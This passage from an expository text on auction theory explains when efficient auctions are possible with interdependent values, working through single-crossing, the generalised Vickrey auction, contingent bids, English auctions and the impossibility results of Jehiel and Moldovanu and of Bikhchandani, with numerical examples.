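Eden and colleagues point out that the local form can hold for a group of bidders but fail for a subset of them. Suppose a third firm that can certainly earn 10 from the tract joins the wildcatters, and the reserve never exceeds 3 units. Firm 3 always has the highest value, so nobody ties for first place and the local condition holds. If firm 3 drops out, the conflict between the other two returns. The global form still holds when any bidder is removed, which makes it more convenient for mechanisms that leave some bidders out.

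Dasgupta and Maskin call the local condition necessary for any auction to be efficient, which is very nearly right. Suppose i and j alone tie for the highest value, and a higher s_i raises both values but raises j's faster. Then i must win when s_i is just below its level at the tie and lose when it is just above, so the efficient rule isn't monotone. But if the two values rise at the same rate, the strict inequality fails without ruling out an efficient auction. This happens at every combination of signals when the item is a pure common value.

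Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci avoid this problem by defining single-crossing without derivatives. If bidder i has strictly the highest value at some combination of signals, raising i's signal s_i alone must never give another bidder a strictly higher value than i's. In their model, with independent signals and additive values, this condition is necessary and sufficient for an efficient rule to be feasible in the Bayesian sense.

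Single-crossing is plausible when each bidder has investigated mainly what the item is worth to them. Dasgupta and Maskin model a bidder's value as the sum of a part common to everyone and a part specific to that bidder, and the bidder's signal as that value plus an error. A high signal is evidence that both parts are high, but only the common part matters to the other bidders. The condition becomes doubtful when someone other than the best-informed bidder would gain most from good news about the item.

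### How little the conflict requires

The wildcatters share an interest in the amount of oil, but only firm 1 has relevant private information. A conflict can also arise without a shared interest. Loiseau and colleagues describe two people who want to buy a house in the countryside. Only Bob knows its condition. The house is worth 100 to Alice in good condition and 1 in bad condition. Bob plans to rebuild it, so it is worth 10 to him either way. If Bob honestly reports good condition in a second-price auction, Alice wins, but he could win the house for 1 by reporting bad condition.

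The conflict in this example can be avoided because Bob's value doesn't vary with his signal. If his price for the house is always exactly 10, he gains nothing by winning and has no reason to lie. But suppose Bob can reuse some of the walls of a sound house, so that it is worth 11 to him, while an unsound one is still worth 10. He will give up a sound house only if losing leaves him with at least 11 more in money than winning would. He will report an unsound house honestly only if that difference is at most 10. No payments can meet both conditions, even though Bob's value depends only on his own signal and Alice has no private information. News that is slightly good for the informed bidder but much better for a rival is enough to cause the conflict.

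A conflict can arise even if good news about the item raises every bidder's value by the same amount. In an example by Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci, several people want a painting that may be a fake, and only one of them, an art dealer, can tell. Each bidder's value is their private liking for the painting, plus a fixed amount if it is genuine. Suppose liking ranges from 0 to 4 and authenticity adds 10. The dealer's value then reveals everything the dealer knows, since it is at most 4 for a fake and at least 10 for an original. If the painting is a fake, a dealer whose liking is 4 values it at 4 and a rival whose liking is 2 values it at 2, so the dealer should win. If it is genuine and the dealer's liking is 0, the dealer values it at 10 and the same rival values it at 12, so the rival should win. The dealer therefore wins with a value of 4 but loses with a value of 10 under the efficient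 rule.

Both sides may also hold information of the same kind. Eden and colleagues imagine two retail chains that want to rent the same location. Each has surveyed local incomes, and the average m of the two surveys is the best estimate. The location is worth 0.06 + m to the first chain, which sells normal goods, and m^1.1 to the second, which sells luxuries. Suppose the second chain's survey result is 1.5. If the first chain's result is 1.2, the location is worth about 1.41 to the first chain and 1.39 to the second. If the first chain's result is 1.8, the values are about 1.71 and 1.73, so an efficient rule would give the location to the second chain. The first chain therefore has a reason to understate local incomes. Giving the location to the wrong chain would waste little value in this case, whereas in the house example, giving the house to Bob instead of Alice would waste most of its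 value.

### Two assumptions behind the impossibility

The result for ex post truthfulness holds however signals are distributed, because the two constraints contain no probabilities, but the Bayesian result depends on the distribution. Dasgupta and Maskin note in a footnote that if single-crossing fails, there is some distribution of independent signals for which no auction is efficient. When signals are correlated, payments that exploit the correlation can restore efficiency. Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci concede that independence is usually unrealistic when values have a common component, but they defend it for cases like the wildcatters, where only one bidder knows anything about that component and so the others' signals have nothing to correlate with.

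Dasgupta and Maskin also assume that nobody can measure s_1 directly, even after the sale, and that only the winning firm can see how much oil there is. Without these assumptions, firm 1's payment could depend on the actual amount of oil as well as on its report. The payments in the two constraints would then differ between true results of 0.8 and 1.5, so they would no longer cancel.

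## Which auction is both efficient and truthful when single-crossing holds?

Under single-crossing, a higher signal never costs a bidder the item under the efficient rule. For any given reports by the rivals, each bidder therefore has a critical signal, above which they win and below which they lose. The generalised Vickrey auction uses the critical signal to set the price:

1. Each bidder reports a signal.
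2. The auctioneer puts the reports into the valuation functions and gives the item to the bidder with the highest computed value.
3. Keeping the rivals' reports fixed, the auctioneer finds the lowest signal at which the winner would still have won.
4. The winner pays what the item would have been worth to them at that signal, and the losers pay nothing.

Suppose two collectors have values v_1 = s_1 + ½s_2 and v_2 = s_2 + ½s_1, and their signals are 8 and 6. Honest reports give values of 11 and 10, so collector 1 wins. Collector 1 would have beaten collector 2's report of 6 with any signal above 6, so the critical signal is 6 and the price is 6 + ½ × 6 = 9. Collector 1 can't change this price, because it depends only on collector 2's report. This is the truthful auction described earlier, in which the winner pays one and a half times the loser's report.

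Charging the rival's computed value, which is 10, would follow Vickrey's own auction in using the second-highest value, but it would reward underreporting. Collector 2's computed value is 6 + ½r_1, where r_1 is collector 1's report. By reporting 6.2 instead of 8, collector 1 would still win and would pay 9.1 instead of 10. The generalised price is 9, which is both collectors' computed value at the critical signal and the lowest price collector 1 could have reached by underreporting while still winning. With private values, the winner's report doesn't affect the rival's value, and the two prices are the same.

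To run this auction, the auctioneer has to know every valuation function and the full range of signals each bidder might have. Maskin calls mechanisms that require this "utterly unworkable in practice". The model treats a signal as a number, but in a real sale it may be a geologist's report or an impression from a tasting. *Instantiating the Contingent Bids Model of Truthful Interdependent Value Auctions* (Ito and Parkes, 2006) points out that bidders for a case of vintage wine would first have to agree with the auctioneer on a language for describing its quality. Maskin prefers auctions whose rules don't depend on such details, a principle that economists call the Wilson doctrine after Robert Wilson.

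### Contingent bids

Dasgupta and Maskin satisfy this principle by letting bidders make their bids depend on the other bidders' values. Collector 1, whose signal is 8, knows that v_2 = s_2 + 4. If v_2 turns out to be some number, s_2 must be that number minus 4, and the painting is worth 8 + ½(v_2 − 4) to collector 1. The honest bid is therefore a schedule,

b_1(v_2) = 6 + ½v_2,

and the same reasoning gives collector 2, whose signal is 6, the schedule

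b_2(v_1) = 4.5 + ½v_1.

The auctioneer looks for a fixed point, a pair of values that satisfies both schedules. The only one is (11, 10), the collectors' true values, so collector 1 wins. The price is the lowest flat bid that would have matched collector 2's schedule. Solving v = 4.5 + ½v gives a price of 9, the same as in the generalised Vickrey auction, but here the auctioneer has used no valuation functions and nobody has reported a signal.

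Single-crossing keeps the slopes of the schedules below 1. Collector 2's bid rises by ½ for each unit of v_1, because s_1 affects v_2 half as much as it affects v_1. Because this slope is below 1, v_1 exceeds b_2(v_1) exactly when v_1 exceeds 9. With an honest schedule, collector 1 therefore wins exactly when winning is profitable.

With two bidders, single-number bids are enough. In an ordinary second-price auction, these collectors would bid 12 and 9, with the same winner and the same price. Maskin showed in 1992 that the two-bidder second-price auction has an efficient equilibrium under single-crossing, even when the bidders are asymmetric. Each bids what the item would be worth if the rival's signal made their values equal. For example, let v_1 = 2s_1 + s_2 and v_2 = s_1 + 3s_2. The values are equal when s_1 = 2s_2, so bidder 1 bids 2½s_1 and bidder 2 bids 5s_2. Bidder 1's bid is higher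 exactly when s_1 exceeds 2s_2, which is also when v_1 exceeds v_2.

With a third bidder, the signals at which two bidders tie can depend on what the third one knows. In Dasgupta and Maskin's three-buyer example, v_1 = s_1 + ½s_2 + ¼s_3, v_2 = s_2 + ¼s_1 + ½s_3 and v_3 = s_3. The first two buyers can't respond to s_3 with single numbers, but they can with schedules:

b_1 = ⅞s_1 + ½v_2, b_2 = ⅞s_2 + ¼v_1 + 7/16 v_3, b_3 = s_3.

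When s_1 and s_2 are both 1, these schedules lead to the efficient winner on either side of s_3 = 1:

| s_3 | Fixed point (v_1, v_2, v_3) | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 1.70, 1.65, 0.80 | Buyer 1 | 1.63 |
| **1.2** | 1.80, 1.85, 1.20 | Buyer 2 | 1.75 |

Sometimes more than one set of values satisfies all the schedules. Dasgupta and Maskin give a two-buyer example in which the true values are 21 and 6, but 14 and 15 also form a fixed point. An auctioneer who picked the second pair would sell to the wrong buyer. To fix this, they add a stage in which the auctioneer publishes the schedules and each buyer picks a fixed point. If the picks disagree, nobody gets the item. Under a technical condition on the valuation functions, buyers can work out one another's signals from honest schedules, so they know which fixed point is the true one.

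Ito and Parkes avoid the problem by restricting what bidders can submit. Each bidder states a stand-alone value and a weight for each rival, and the bid is the stand-alone value plus the weighted sum of the rivals' values. If the weights are not negative and each bidder's weights sum to less than 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and a computer can find it by applying the schedules repeatedly from any starting point. For the two collectors, starting from (0, 0) gives (6, 4.5), then (8.25, 7.5), then (9.75, 8.63), and the larger of the two errors halves at every step. If the weights sum to 1, the fixed point may not be unique. With a pure common value v_1 = v_2 = s_1 + s_2, for example, each bidder's honest schedule is to bid the other's value, which is a weight of 1, so any number is a fixed point.

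Ito and Parkes extend the method to sales of several goods in which each bidder wants one particular bundle, but the allocation is then only approximately efficient. They also let the seller add a dummy bidder to raise revenue.

### One rival at a time

Perry and Reny (1999), in *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, consider Dasgupta and Maskin's auction too complex because bidders must submit entire schedules and the auctioneer must find every fixed point. They propose a two-round auction. In the first round, bidders report their signals and the auctioneer publishes the reports. In the second, each bidder submits a separate bid against each rival. A bidder who outbids every rival in these two-way contests wins the item and pays the highest of the bids that rivals made against that bidder.

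In the three-buyer example with s_3 = 0.8, buyers 1 and 2 learn buyer 3's signal in the first round. Each can then work out what signal the other would need for the two of them to tie. Buyer 1 bids 1.75 against buyer 2, who bids 1.63 against buyer 1. Buyer 3 bids 0.8 against each of them, and buyer 1 bids more than 0.8 against buyer 3, so buyer 1 wins and pays 1.63. After the first round, each contest is a two-bidder second-price auction, so a single number is enough for each bid.

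Perry and Reny designed an auction for several identical units. Suppose two bidders compete for two units. If bidder 1 gets one unit, bidder 2 can't get both, so the auctioneer should compare bidder 1's value for a first unit with bidder 2's extra value for a second. If bidder 1 gets both, bidder 2 gets none, so the auctioneer should also compare bidder 1's extra value for a second unit with bidder 2's value for a first. Each comparison is a contest over a single item. With more bidders, each one submits a bid for every combination of rival and units at stake. The auction has an efficient equilibrium if no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before and single-crossing holds for all of these comparisons. Perry and Reny use the auction to construct an efficient equilibrium for a simplified version of the spectrum auctions run by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), though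 they concede that bidders may not always find that equilibrium natural.

Dasgupta and Maskin's auction also works when the goods differ. In one of their examples, buyer 1 values good A at 3s_1 + s_2, good B at 2s_1, and the pair at 5s_1 + 2s_2. Buyer 2's values, in the same order, are 2s_2 + ½s_1, 2s_2 + s_1, and 4s_2 + 2s_1. If s_1 is 3 and s_2 is 2, buyer 1 should get both goods, for a total value of 19. With s_2 still at 2, B should go to buyer 2 if s_1 is below 2, and A should too if s_1 is below 1. For each good, buyer 1 pays what it would add to buyer 2's value at the s_1 where the efficient owner changes. This is 6 for B and 5 for A, so buyer 1 pays 11 and gains 8.

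Both auctions give losing bidders only a weak reason to be honest. In Perry and Reny's auction, a bidder's first-round report affects only the contests between other bidders. In Dasgupta and Maskin's, buyer 3 has no chance of winning, so he loses nothing by submitting a false schedule, even though it determines which of the other two wins. Honest reporting is still a best reply, but so are many false reports. Perry and Reny suggest replacing the first-round reports with bids that bidders may not go below in the second round, which gives them a somewhat stronger reason to be honest. Dasgupta and Maskin prefer to look for an open auction.

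### The English auction with unequal bidders

In an English auction, buyer 3 quits when the price reaches s_3, so the others learn s_3. If buyer 3 quits at 0.8, buyer 2 stays in until 1.63, and buyer 1 wins at that price. If buyer 3 quits at 1.2, buyer 1 stays in until 1.75, and buyer 2 wins at that price. The winners and prices are the same as under contingent bids, but each bidder only has to decide at each moment whether to stay in or quit, and the auctioneer only has to watch who is still in.

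The English auction has an efficient equilibrium under single-crossing when there are two bidders, because it is then equivalent to the second-price auction. With three or more, single-crossing isn't enough. Birulin and Izmalkov (2009), in *On Efficiency of the English Auction*, discuss an example that Perry and Reny published later, with signals between 0 and 1 and values

v_1 = s_1 + s_2s_3, v_2 = s_2 + ½s_1, v_3 = s_3.

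Suppose bidder 1's signal is 0.3. A bidder in an English auction normally quits when the item would be worth exactly the current price if the remaining rivals were also about to quit. Bidder 1 reaches this point at two prices. At 0.4, the rivals' signals would be 0.25 and 0.4, and at 0.75, they would be 0.6 and 0.75. Between these prices, the item would be worth less than its price. At 0.6, for instance, it would be worth 0.57. Above 0.75, rivals who are still in must have such high signals that the item would again be worth more than its price. Bidder 1 would like to leave at 0.4 and return at 0.75, but the rules don't allow bidders to return. Perry and Reny proved that this auction has no efficient equilibrium.

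Birulin and Izmalkov's generalized single-crossing condition concerns bidders who tie for the highest value. If the signals of some of them rise slightly, at least one of the bidders whose signals rose must still have the highest value. Single-crossing requires this only when one signal rises. In the example, all three values are 0.75 when the signals are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75. If s_2 and s_3 both rise by 0.01, v_2 and v_3 rise by 0.01 but v_1 rises by about 0.0135, so bidder 1 alone has the highest value even though s_1 did not change.

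If the generalized condition holds everywhere, the English auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium. If it fails at some combination of signals away from the extremes, there is no efficient equilibrium, apart from a few special cases. In *Asymmetric English auctions* (2003), Krishna had already found two conditions, each sufficient for an efficient equilibrium. Under average crossing, when one tied bidder's signal rises, each other tied bidder's value rises by less than the average increase among the tied bidders. Under cyclical crossing, the bidders have a fixed circular order, and a signal affects its owner's value most and each following bidder's value less.

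The generalised Vickrey auction is efficient under ordinary single-crossing alone, so it is efficient in Perry and Reny's example even though the English auction isn't. In 2003, Izmalkov proposed an English auction that lets bidders return after dropping out, which is also efficient under weaker conditions. Birulin and Izmalkov warn that bidders could use exits and returns to signal to one another and collude.

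### Other equilibria

An auction that has an efficient equilibrium may also have inefficient ones. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, show that the two-bidder second-price auction has uncountably many inefficient ex post equilibria, even under single-crossing. Suppose the two collectors' signals lie between 0 and 10. In the efficient equilibrium, each bids one and a half times their signal. In one inefficient equilibrium, they bid the same way except when their own signal is between 4 and 6. In that range, collector 1 bids 6 + ½s_1, which is at least 8, and collector 2 bids 4 + ½s_2, which is at most 7. If the signals are 4.5 and 5.5, collector 1 wins a painting worth 7.25 to them and pays 6.75. The painting is worth 7.75 to collector 2, who would have had to pay 8.25 to win it. Neither could have gained by bidding differently,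 and the same is true at every other combination of signals.

The generalised Vickrey auction has the same problem, because reporting a signal of 6 in that auction has the same effect as bidding 9 here. With private values, a second-price auction also has inefficient equilibria, but only when some bidder uses a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. With interdependent values, some inefficient equilibria involve no dominated strategies.

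Chung and Ely therefore eliminate dominated strategies repeatedly. A collector whose signal is below 4 should never bid 9, because the painting is worth less than 9 to them even if the rival's signal is 10. A collector whose signal is above 9 should bid more, because the painting is worth more than 9 even if the rival's signal is 0. Everyone can then infer that a rival who bids 9 has a signal between 4 and 9. This makes the painting worth between s_i + 2 and s_i + 4½ to a collector facing that bid, so collectors with signals below 4½ or above 7 should not bid 9 either. The next round leaves signals from 5½ to 6¾. The range halves each time and closes in on 6, the signal that goes with a bid of 9 in the efficient equilibrium. Chung and Ely prove that with two bidders, single-crossing is enough for this process to leave only efficient outcomes. The argument requires bidders to trust one another's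 reasoning through many rounds, because any fixed number of rounds leaves some small departures from efficient bidding.

The condition is stricter with more bidders. If v_i = s_i + β × (the sum of the other signals), the generalised Vickrey auction has an efficient equilibrium whenever β is at most 1. With n ≥ 3 bidders, elimination leads to that equilibrium only if β is below 1/(n − 1), which means a bidder's own signal affects the bidder's value more than all the other signals combined. Three collectors with β = ½ just miss this condition. The revelation principle doesn't hold for repeated elimination, so an auction in which bidders don't simply report signals might still succeed where the generalised Vickrey auction fails.

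Equally efficient equilibria can also differ in revenue. In an example by Perry and Reny, v_1 = 2 + 3s_1 + s_2 and v_2 = 2s_1 + 2s_2, with signals between 0 and 1, so bidder 1 always has the higher value. In the efficient equilibria of a second-price auction, bidder 2 never wins and can bid either 2s_2 or 1 + s_2. The seller earns more when bidder 2 bids 1 + s_2, provided s_2 is below 1.

### Honesty whatever the rivals report

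In all of these auctions, honesty is a best reply only when rivals are also honest. In a Bocconi University working paper dated 5 February 2026, Feng and Wu study how much an auctioneer can achieve when honesty must be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the rivals' true signals and reports. They call this condition ex post strategy-proofness.

The efficient two-collector auction fails this test. Feng and Wu's argument shows that when signals can be any number from 0 to 10, every auction in which a collector's report affects their own chance of winning also fails. A collector with a signal of 7 values the painting at anything from 7 to 12, depending on the rival's true signal, and one with a signal of 6 values it at anything from 6 to 11. Suppose that, for some report by the rival, reporting 7 gives a better chance of winning than reporting 6. The extra charge for reporting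 7, divided by the extra chance of winning, must be at most 7, or a collector with a signal of 7 would sometimes prefer to report 6. It must also be at least 11, or a collector with a signal of 6 would sometimes prefer to report 7. No charge satisfies both conditions, so the two reports must give the same chance of winning. The same reasoning applies to any two signals whose ranges of values overlap. A chain of such overlaps links any two signals between 0 and 10, so all reports must give the same chance.

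The result is less severe when signals are far apart. If the only signals are 0, 5 and 10, a collector's value lies between 0 and 5, 5 and 10, or 10 and 15, depending on their own signal. These ranges touch but don't overlap, so the auctioneer can sell to the collector with the higher signal and still make honest bidding a dominant strategy. When values have the form s_i + βs_j and signals are evenly spaced, this works only when the gap between neighbouring signals is at least β times the whole range of signals. With eleven signals from 0 to 10, β can be at most 0.1.

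Feng and Wu replace single-crossing with a stronger version for efficient auctions. A bidder who has the highest value at one signal must also have it at every higher signal and at every signal, even a lower one, that is linked to the first by overlaps. When signals vary continuously, this rules out nearly every case in which efficiency depends on the bidders' information, so auctions that are efficient in such cases must rely on rivals being honest.

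### What the bidders have to know

With contingent bids, the seller doesn't need to know the valuation functions, but the bidders still need to know something about them. To write down 6 + ½v_2, collector 1 must know how s_1 and s_2 enter v_2. For the equilibrium to be efficient, this must also be common knowledge among the bidders, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

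Dasgupta and Maskin reply that bidders need to know much less. With two bidders, each schedule has to be right only at the point where the bid equals the rival's value. For the two collectors, these points are 12 and 9. It is enough for collector 1 to have learned from similar sales that the painting tends to be worth more to collector 1 than to collector 2 when collector 2's value is below 12, and less when it is above 12. Collector 1 doesn't need to know what kind of information collector 2 has. Dasgupta and Maskin add that first-price and second-price auctions also require some common knowledge, since bidders can't work out equilibrium bids without it.

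They also argue that a bidder who knows nothing about the rival's valuation function is no worse off than in an ordinary second-price auction, because they can submit a flat bid. However, a flat bid can lead to an inefficient allocation. If collector 1 has a signal of 8, they might bid a flat 10.5, the painting's expected value given that signal. When collector 2's signal is 6, collector 1 still wins and pays 9. But when collector 2's signal is 7.5, collector 2's schedule gives a bid of about 10.9, so collector 2 wins even though the painting is worth 11.5 to them and 11.75 to collector 1.

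## What changes when a bidder holds more than one piece of information?

The auctions so far summarize each bidder's information in one number. Dasgupta and Maskin drop this assumption in an example with two bidders for an oil tract that has an eastern and a western half. Each bidder i has a private drilling cost c_i. Bidder 1 has privately estimated the oil in the eastern half, q_1, and bidder 2 the oil in the western half, q_2. Oil sells at 1 a unit, so bidder i's value is

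v_i = q_1 + q_2 − c_i.

Both bidders would extract the same oil, so the tract should go to the one with the lower cost.

Suppose c_2 = 4. If bidder 1's estimate and cost are (5, 3), bidder 1 should win. If they are (7, 5), bidder 2 should win. But the tract is worth q_2 + 2 to bidder 1 in both cases. If bidder 1's signals reveal nothing about bidder 2's, then any given bid gives bidder 1 the same chance of winning and the same expected profit in both cases, so bidder 1 has no reason to bid differently. The difference matters only to bidder 2, who values the tract at q_2 + 1 in the first case and q_2 + 3 in the second.

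Dasgupta and Maskin generalize this in their Proposition 3. Suppose one bidder's signal has several components and is independent of the other bidders' signals. Suppose two of this bidder's signals give the bidder the same value whatever the others know, but the efficient winner sometimes differs between them. Then no auction is efficient in a regular equilibrium, where a bidder behaves the same way at any two signals that lead to the same decision problem. The result requires independence because otherwise the bidder might infer different things about the rivals from the two signals, and so face different decisions.

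The reason the proposition covers only regular equilibria is less obvious. In the earlier house example, Bob was willing to report the house's condition honestly when his price equalled his value, which was 10 whatever the condition. That equilibrium is not regular, because Bob behaves differently in two situations that are the same to him. It also depends on the auctioneer knowing that his value is 10. If his value could be anything from 5 to 15 and only he knew it, a fixed price would leave him indifferent at just one value. At any other value, he would report whatever condition got him the outcome he preferred.

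A bidder can know several things without causing this problem. The art dealer's value, for example, revealed both the dealer's liking for the painting and its authenticity, because authenticity added so much. If authenticity adds only 2, a dealer with a value of 3 might have a liking of 3 for a fake or a liking of 1 for an original. A rival whose liking is 2 values the fake at 2 and the original at 4, so the dealer should win if the painting is a fake and lose if it is an original.

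Encoding two numbers as one, for example by interleaving their digits, does not help either. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that values would then no longer rise steadily or change continuously with the signal, properties that the one-dimensional results usually require.

### Information that matters only to others

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove an impossibility result that is not limited to regular equilibria. It covers any choice among alternatives, such as who gets which goods. They assume that signals are independent across participants and that each value is a weighted sum of signals. They require only Bayesian truthfulness, which is weaker than ex post truthfulness, so their theorems also rule out efficient mechanisms that are ex post truthful.

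Jehiel and Moldovanu study how a participant's expected payoff varies with their true signals when everyone is honest. For any fixed report, the chance of each alternative is fixed, so the expected payoff is a linear function of the true signals. An honest participant gets the highest of these linear functions at every point, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. A convex function has second derivatives almost everywhere, and its cross-derivatives are equal, so the order of differentiating by two signals doesn't matter. They compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained doesn't depend on the path.

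In the drilling example, we can describe bidder 1's information by t_1 = q_1 − c_1 and q_1. Let U(t_1, q_1) be bidder 1's expected profit and P(t_1, q_1) the chance of winning, both averaged over bidder 2's signals. The tract is worth t_1 + q_2 to bidder 1, so

∂U/∂t_1 = P and ∂U/∂q_1 = 0.

Differentiating the first equation with respect to q_1 and the second with respect to t_1 gives ∂P/∂q_1 = 0, so for a given t_1, the chance of winning can't depend on q_1. But under the efficient rule, bidder 1 wins when c_2 exceeds q_1 − t_1, which becomes less likely as q_1 rises.

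Suppose a participant has two private signals about an alternative, one that affects their own value for it and one that affects only someone else's. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove (Theorem 4.2) that if the second signal changes the chance that the efficient rule picks that alternative, no efficient mechanism is truthful. This is true even if the effect on the other person is very small. In a version of the drilling example where each bidder's estimate has only a tiny weight in the rival's value, efficiency is still impossible, although the possible loss is also tiny.

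### The congruence condition

In the drilling example, two facts affect bidder 1's value for the same outcome. Jehiel and Moldovanu's main result, Theorem 4.4, shows that the conflict remains even if each participant has only one signal about each alternative and cares about all of these signals.

Suppose a regulator must choose between technical standards A and B for two firms. Firm 1 has a signal about each, s_A and s_B. Standard A gives both firms s_A, while standard B gives s_B to firm 1 only. Both firms' values also include terms that depend on firm 2's signals. Firm 1's information therefore adds 2s_A to the total value of A and s_B to the total value of B, so A is the efficient choice when 2s_A − s_B exceeds a number Z that depends only on firm 2's signals.

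Let P_A be the chance that the regulator chooses A, averaged over firm 2's signals. The slopes of firm 1's expected payoff are P_A in the direction of s_A and 1 − P_A in the direction of s_B. Equal cross-derivatives require

∂P_A/∂s_B = −∂P_A/∂s_A,

so P_A doesn't change when both signals rise by the same amount. It can depend only on s_A − s_B. Efficiency requires it to depend on 2s_A − s_B instead. For example, firm 1 has no preference between the standards when its signals are (3, 3) or when they are (5, 5), so no payment can separate the two cases. But 2s_A − s_B is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. If Z = 4, the regulator should choose B in the first case and A in the second.

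In general, let a_A and a_B be the weights of s_A and s_B in firm 1's own values, and b_A and b_B their weights in firm 2's. Truthfulness keeps P_A constant along lines of slope a_A/a_B in the plane of firm 1's signals, while efficiency keeps it constant along lines of slope (a_A + b_A)/(a_B + b_B). Both are possible only if

a_A/a_B = (a_A + b_A)/(a_B + b_B).

Jehiel and Moldovanu call this a congruence condition between the private and social rates of information substitution. The left side is the rise in s_B that offsets a unit rise in s_A when firm 1 compares the standards for itself. The right side is the rise that offsets it when the regulator compares total values. The two are equal when b_A/a_A = b_B/a_B, which means firm 1's two signals affect firm 2 in the same proportion as they affect firm 1. With more firms, the sums on the right include all their weights.

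The condition holds in two familiar cases. With private values, b_A and b_B are both zero. A bidder can then know any number of facts about a good without violating the condition, because those facts don't affect anyone else's value and the bidder's own value summarizes them all. The condition also holds if the participants are symmetric, meaning that each signal affects everyone's value equally, so that b_A = a_A and b_B = a_B.

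When each participant has only one signal, there are no cross-derivatives to compare, and an inequality replaces the equation. If a higher signal raises the participant's own value more for one alternative than for another, it must also raise total value more for that alternative. Under this condition, Jehiel and Moldovanu construct an efficient mechanism whose payments don't depend on how signals are distributed. For a single item, the condition amounts to single-crossing, which requires bidder i's signal to add more to total value when i wins than when a rival does.

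*Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) describes maximizing welfare with multidimensional signals as generically impossible, even in a Bayesian equilibrium. "Generically" here means for all weights except a closed set of measure zero. Suppose a_A = a_B = 1, and draw b_A and b_B independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The congruence condition holds only if the two draws are exactly equal, which has probability zero, whereas an inequality can hold for a range of weights. Genericity does not measure how much welfare is lost when the condition narrowly fails, and the exceptions include private values, which much of auction theory assumes.

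### Ex post truthfulness and constant rules

When efficiency is impossible, even a rule that makes some use of the bidders' information can be impossible if honesty must be ex post optimal. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation*, show that in generic settings with multidimensional signals, interdependent values and payments, the only deterministic rules that are ex post truthful are constant, meaning they choose the same alternative whatever the participants report.

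The proof has a geometric idea behind it, which Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation*, illustrate with two bidders whose values are

v_1 = p_1 + c_1c_2 and v_2 = p_2 + c_1c_2.

Bidder i privately knows two signals, p_i and c_i, each between 0 and 1, and the seller must sell the item to one of the two bidders. Here c_i is not a cost, and a higher c_i raises both bidders' values. Under an ex post truthful rule, each bidder faces a price for winning that depends only on the rival's signals, and wins when their value exceeds that price. Since exactly one bidder wins, both must be indifferent between winning and losing at the same combinations of signals. These combinations form a surface in the four-dimensional space of signals, separating the region where bidder 1 wins from the region where bidder 2 wins.

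Start at a point on the surface, and raise p_1 by c_2 times a small amount ε while lowering c_1 by ε. Bidder 1's value and price don't change, so the new point is still on the surface. Bidder 2's value falls by c_2ε, so bidder 2's price must fall by the same amount. If k_p and k_c are the rates at which that price changes with p_1 and c_1, then

c_2k_p − k_c = −c_2.

Bidder 2's price can't depend on c_2, so neither can k_p or k_c. But for the same p_1 and c_1, the surface includes points with many different values of c_2, and the equation must hold at all of them. The only solution is k_p = −1 and k_c = 0, so bidder 2's price must fall as p_1 rises. If p_1 alone increases from a point on the surface, bidder 1's value rises above bidder 1's price and bidder 2's price falls below bidder 2's value, so both should win. Since both can't win, no such surface exists, and the same bidder must always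 win.

This derivation assumes that prices change smoothly, but Jehiel and colleagues show that prices with jumps fail as well. The first step has no counterpart when each bidder has only one signal, because bidder 1 then has no second signal to trade against the first. In the general theorem, certain rates of information substitution must be the same for all participants along the boundary between two alternatives. This requirement gives a system of differential equations that generic valuation functions don't satisfy.

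The theorem doesn't cover lotteries, and it depends on the ex post requirement. With independent uniform signals, an ordinary second-price auction in this example has a Bayesian equilibrium in which the winner does depend on the signals.

### When the seller can keep the item

Bikhchandani replies that most auctions don't meet the theorem's assumption that, for every pair of outcomes, at least two participants care which one occurs. A bidder in an ordinary auction cares only about what they receive and pay. If the seller may keep the item, bidder 2 doesn't care whether bidder 1 gets it or nobody does. The boundary between these two outcomes therefore must match only bidder 1's indifference condition. The seller can leave the item unsold when the bidders' values are close, which separates the region where bidder 1 wins from the region where bidder 2 wins.

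With the same valuation functions, let bidder 1's price be p_2 + c_2 and bidder 2's be p_1 + c_1. Each bidder buys if their value exceeds their price. Because c_1 is at most 1, bidder 1's price is at least p_2 + c_1c_2, which is bidder 2's value. Similarly, bidder 2's price is at least bidder 1's value, so only the bidder with the higher value can buy. The rule is ex post truthful because neither bidder can affect their own price.

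To find such prices in general, Bikhchandani fixes the rival's signals and groups a bidder's signals into indifference curves, along which that bidder's value is constant but the rival's can vary. The bidder wins only on curves where the bidder's value exceeds the rival's highest value on the curve. The price is the bidder's value on the curve where these two values are equal. This extends the generalised Vickrey auction by replacing the critical signal with a pivotal curve. The method works if values are continuous and never fall as signals rise, and if a rise in a bidder's signals raises that bidder's value by at least as much as any rival's. Bikhchandani also extends the method to several goods when no bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts.

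In the example, lower prices of p_2 + c_2² for bidder 1 and p_1 + c_1² for bidder 2 also give a truthful rule that never sells to both. The two rules compare as follows:

| Signals (p_1, c_1), (p_2, c_2) | Values | Higher prices | Lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0.9, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6)** | 1.20, 0.70 | Bidder 1 pays 1.00 | Bidder 1 pays 0.76 |
| **(0.6, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6)** | 0.90, 0.70 | Unsold | Bidder 1 pays 0.76 |
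| **(0.5, 0.2), (0.4, 0.8)** | 0.66, 0.56 | Unsold | Bidder 2 pays 0.54 |

The lower prices produce more sales but sometimes pick the wrong winner, as in the last row. Even there, selling to bidder 2 creates more value than not selling. Bikhchandani proves that the higher prices are the best available to a seller who must never sell to the lower-value bidder, for instance to prevent resale. He also shows that no ex post truthful rule does better than the lower prices at some combinations of signals without doing worse at others. When both bidders have the same signals (p, c), both values and both prices equal p + c². If the seller lowered bidder 1's price there, bidder 1 would sometimes win when the item was worth more to bidder 2, and if the seller raised it, bidder 1 would sometimes lose when the item was worth more to bidder 1.

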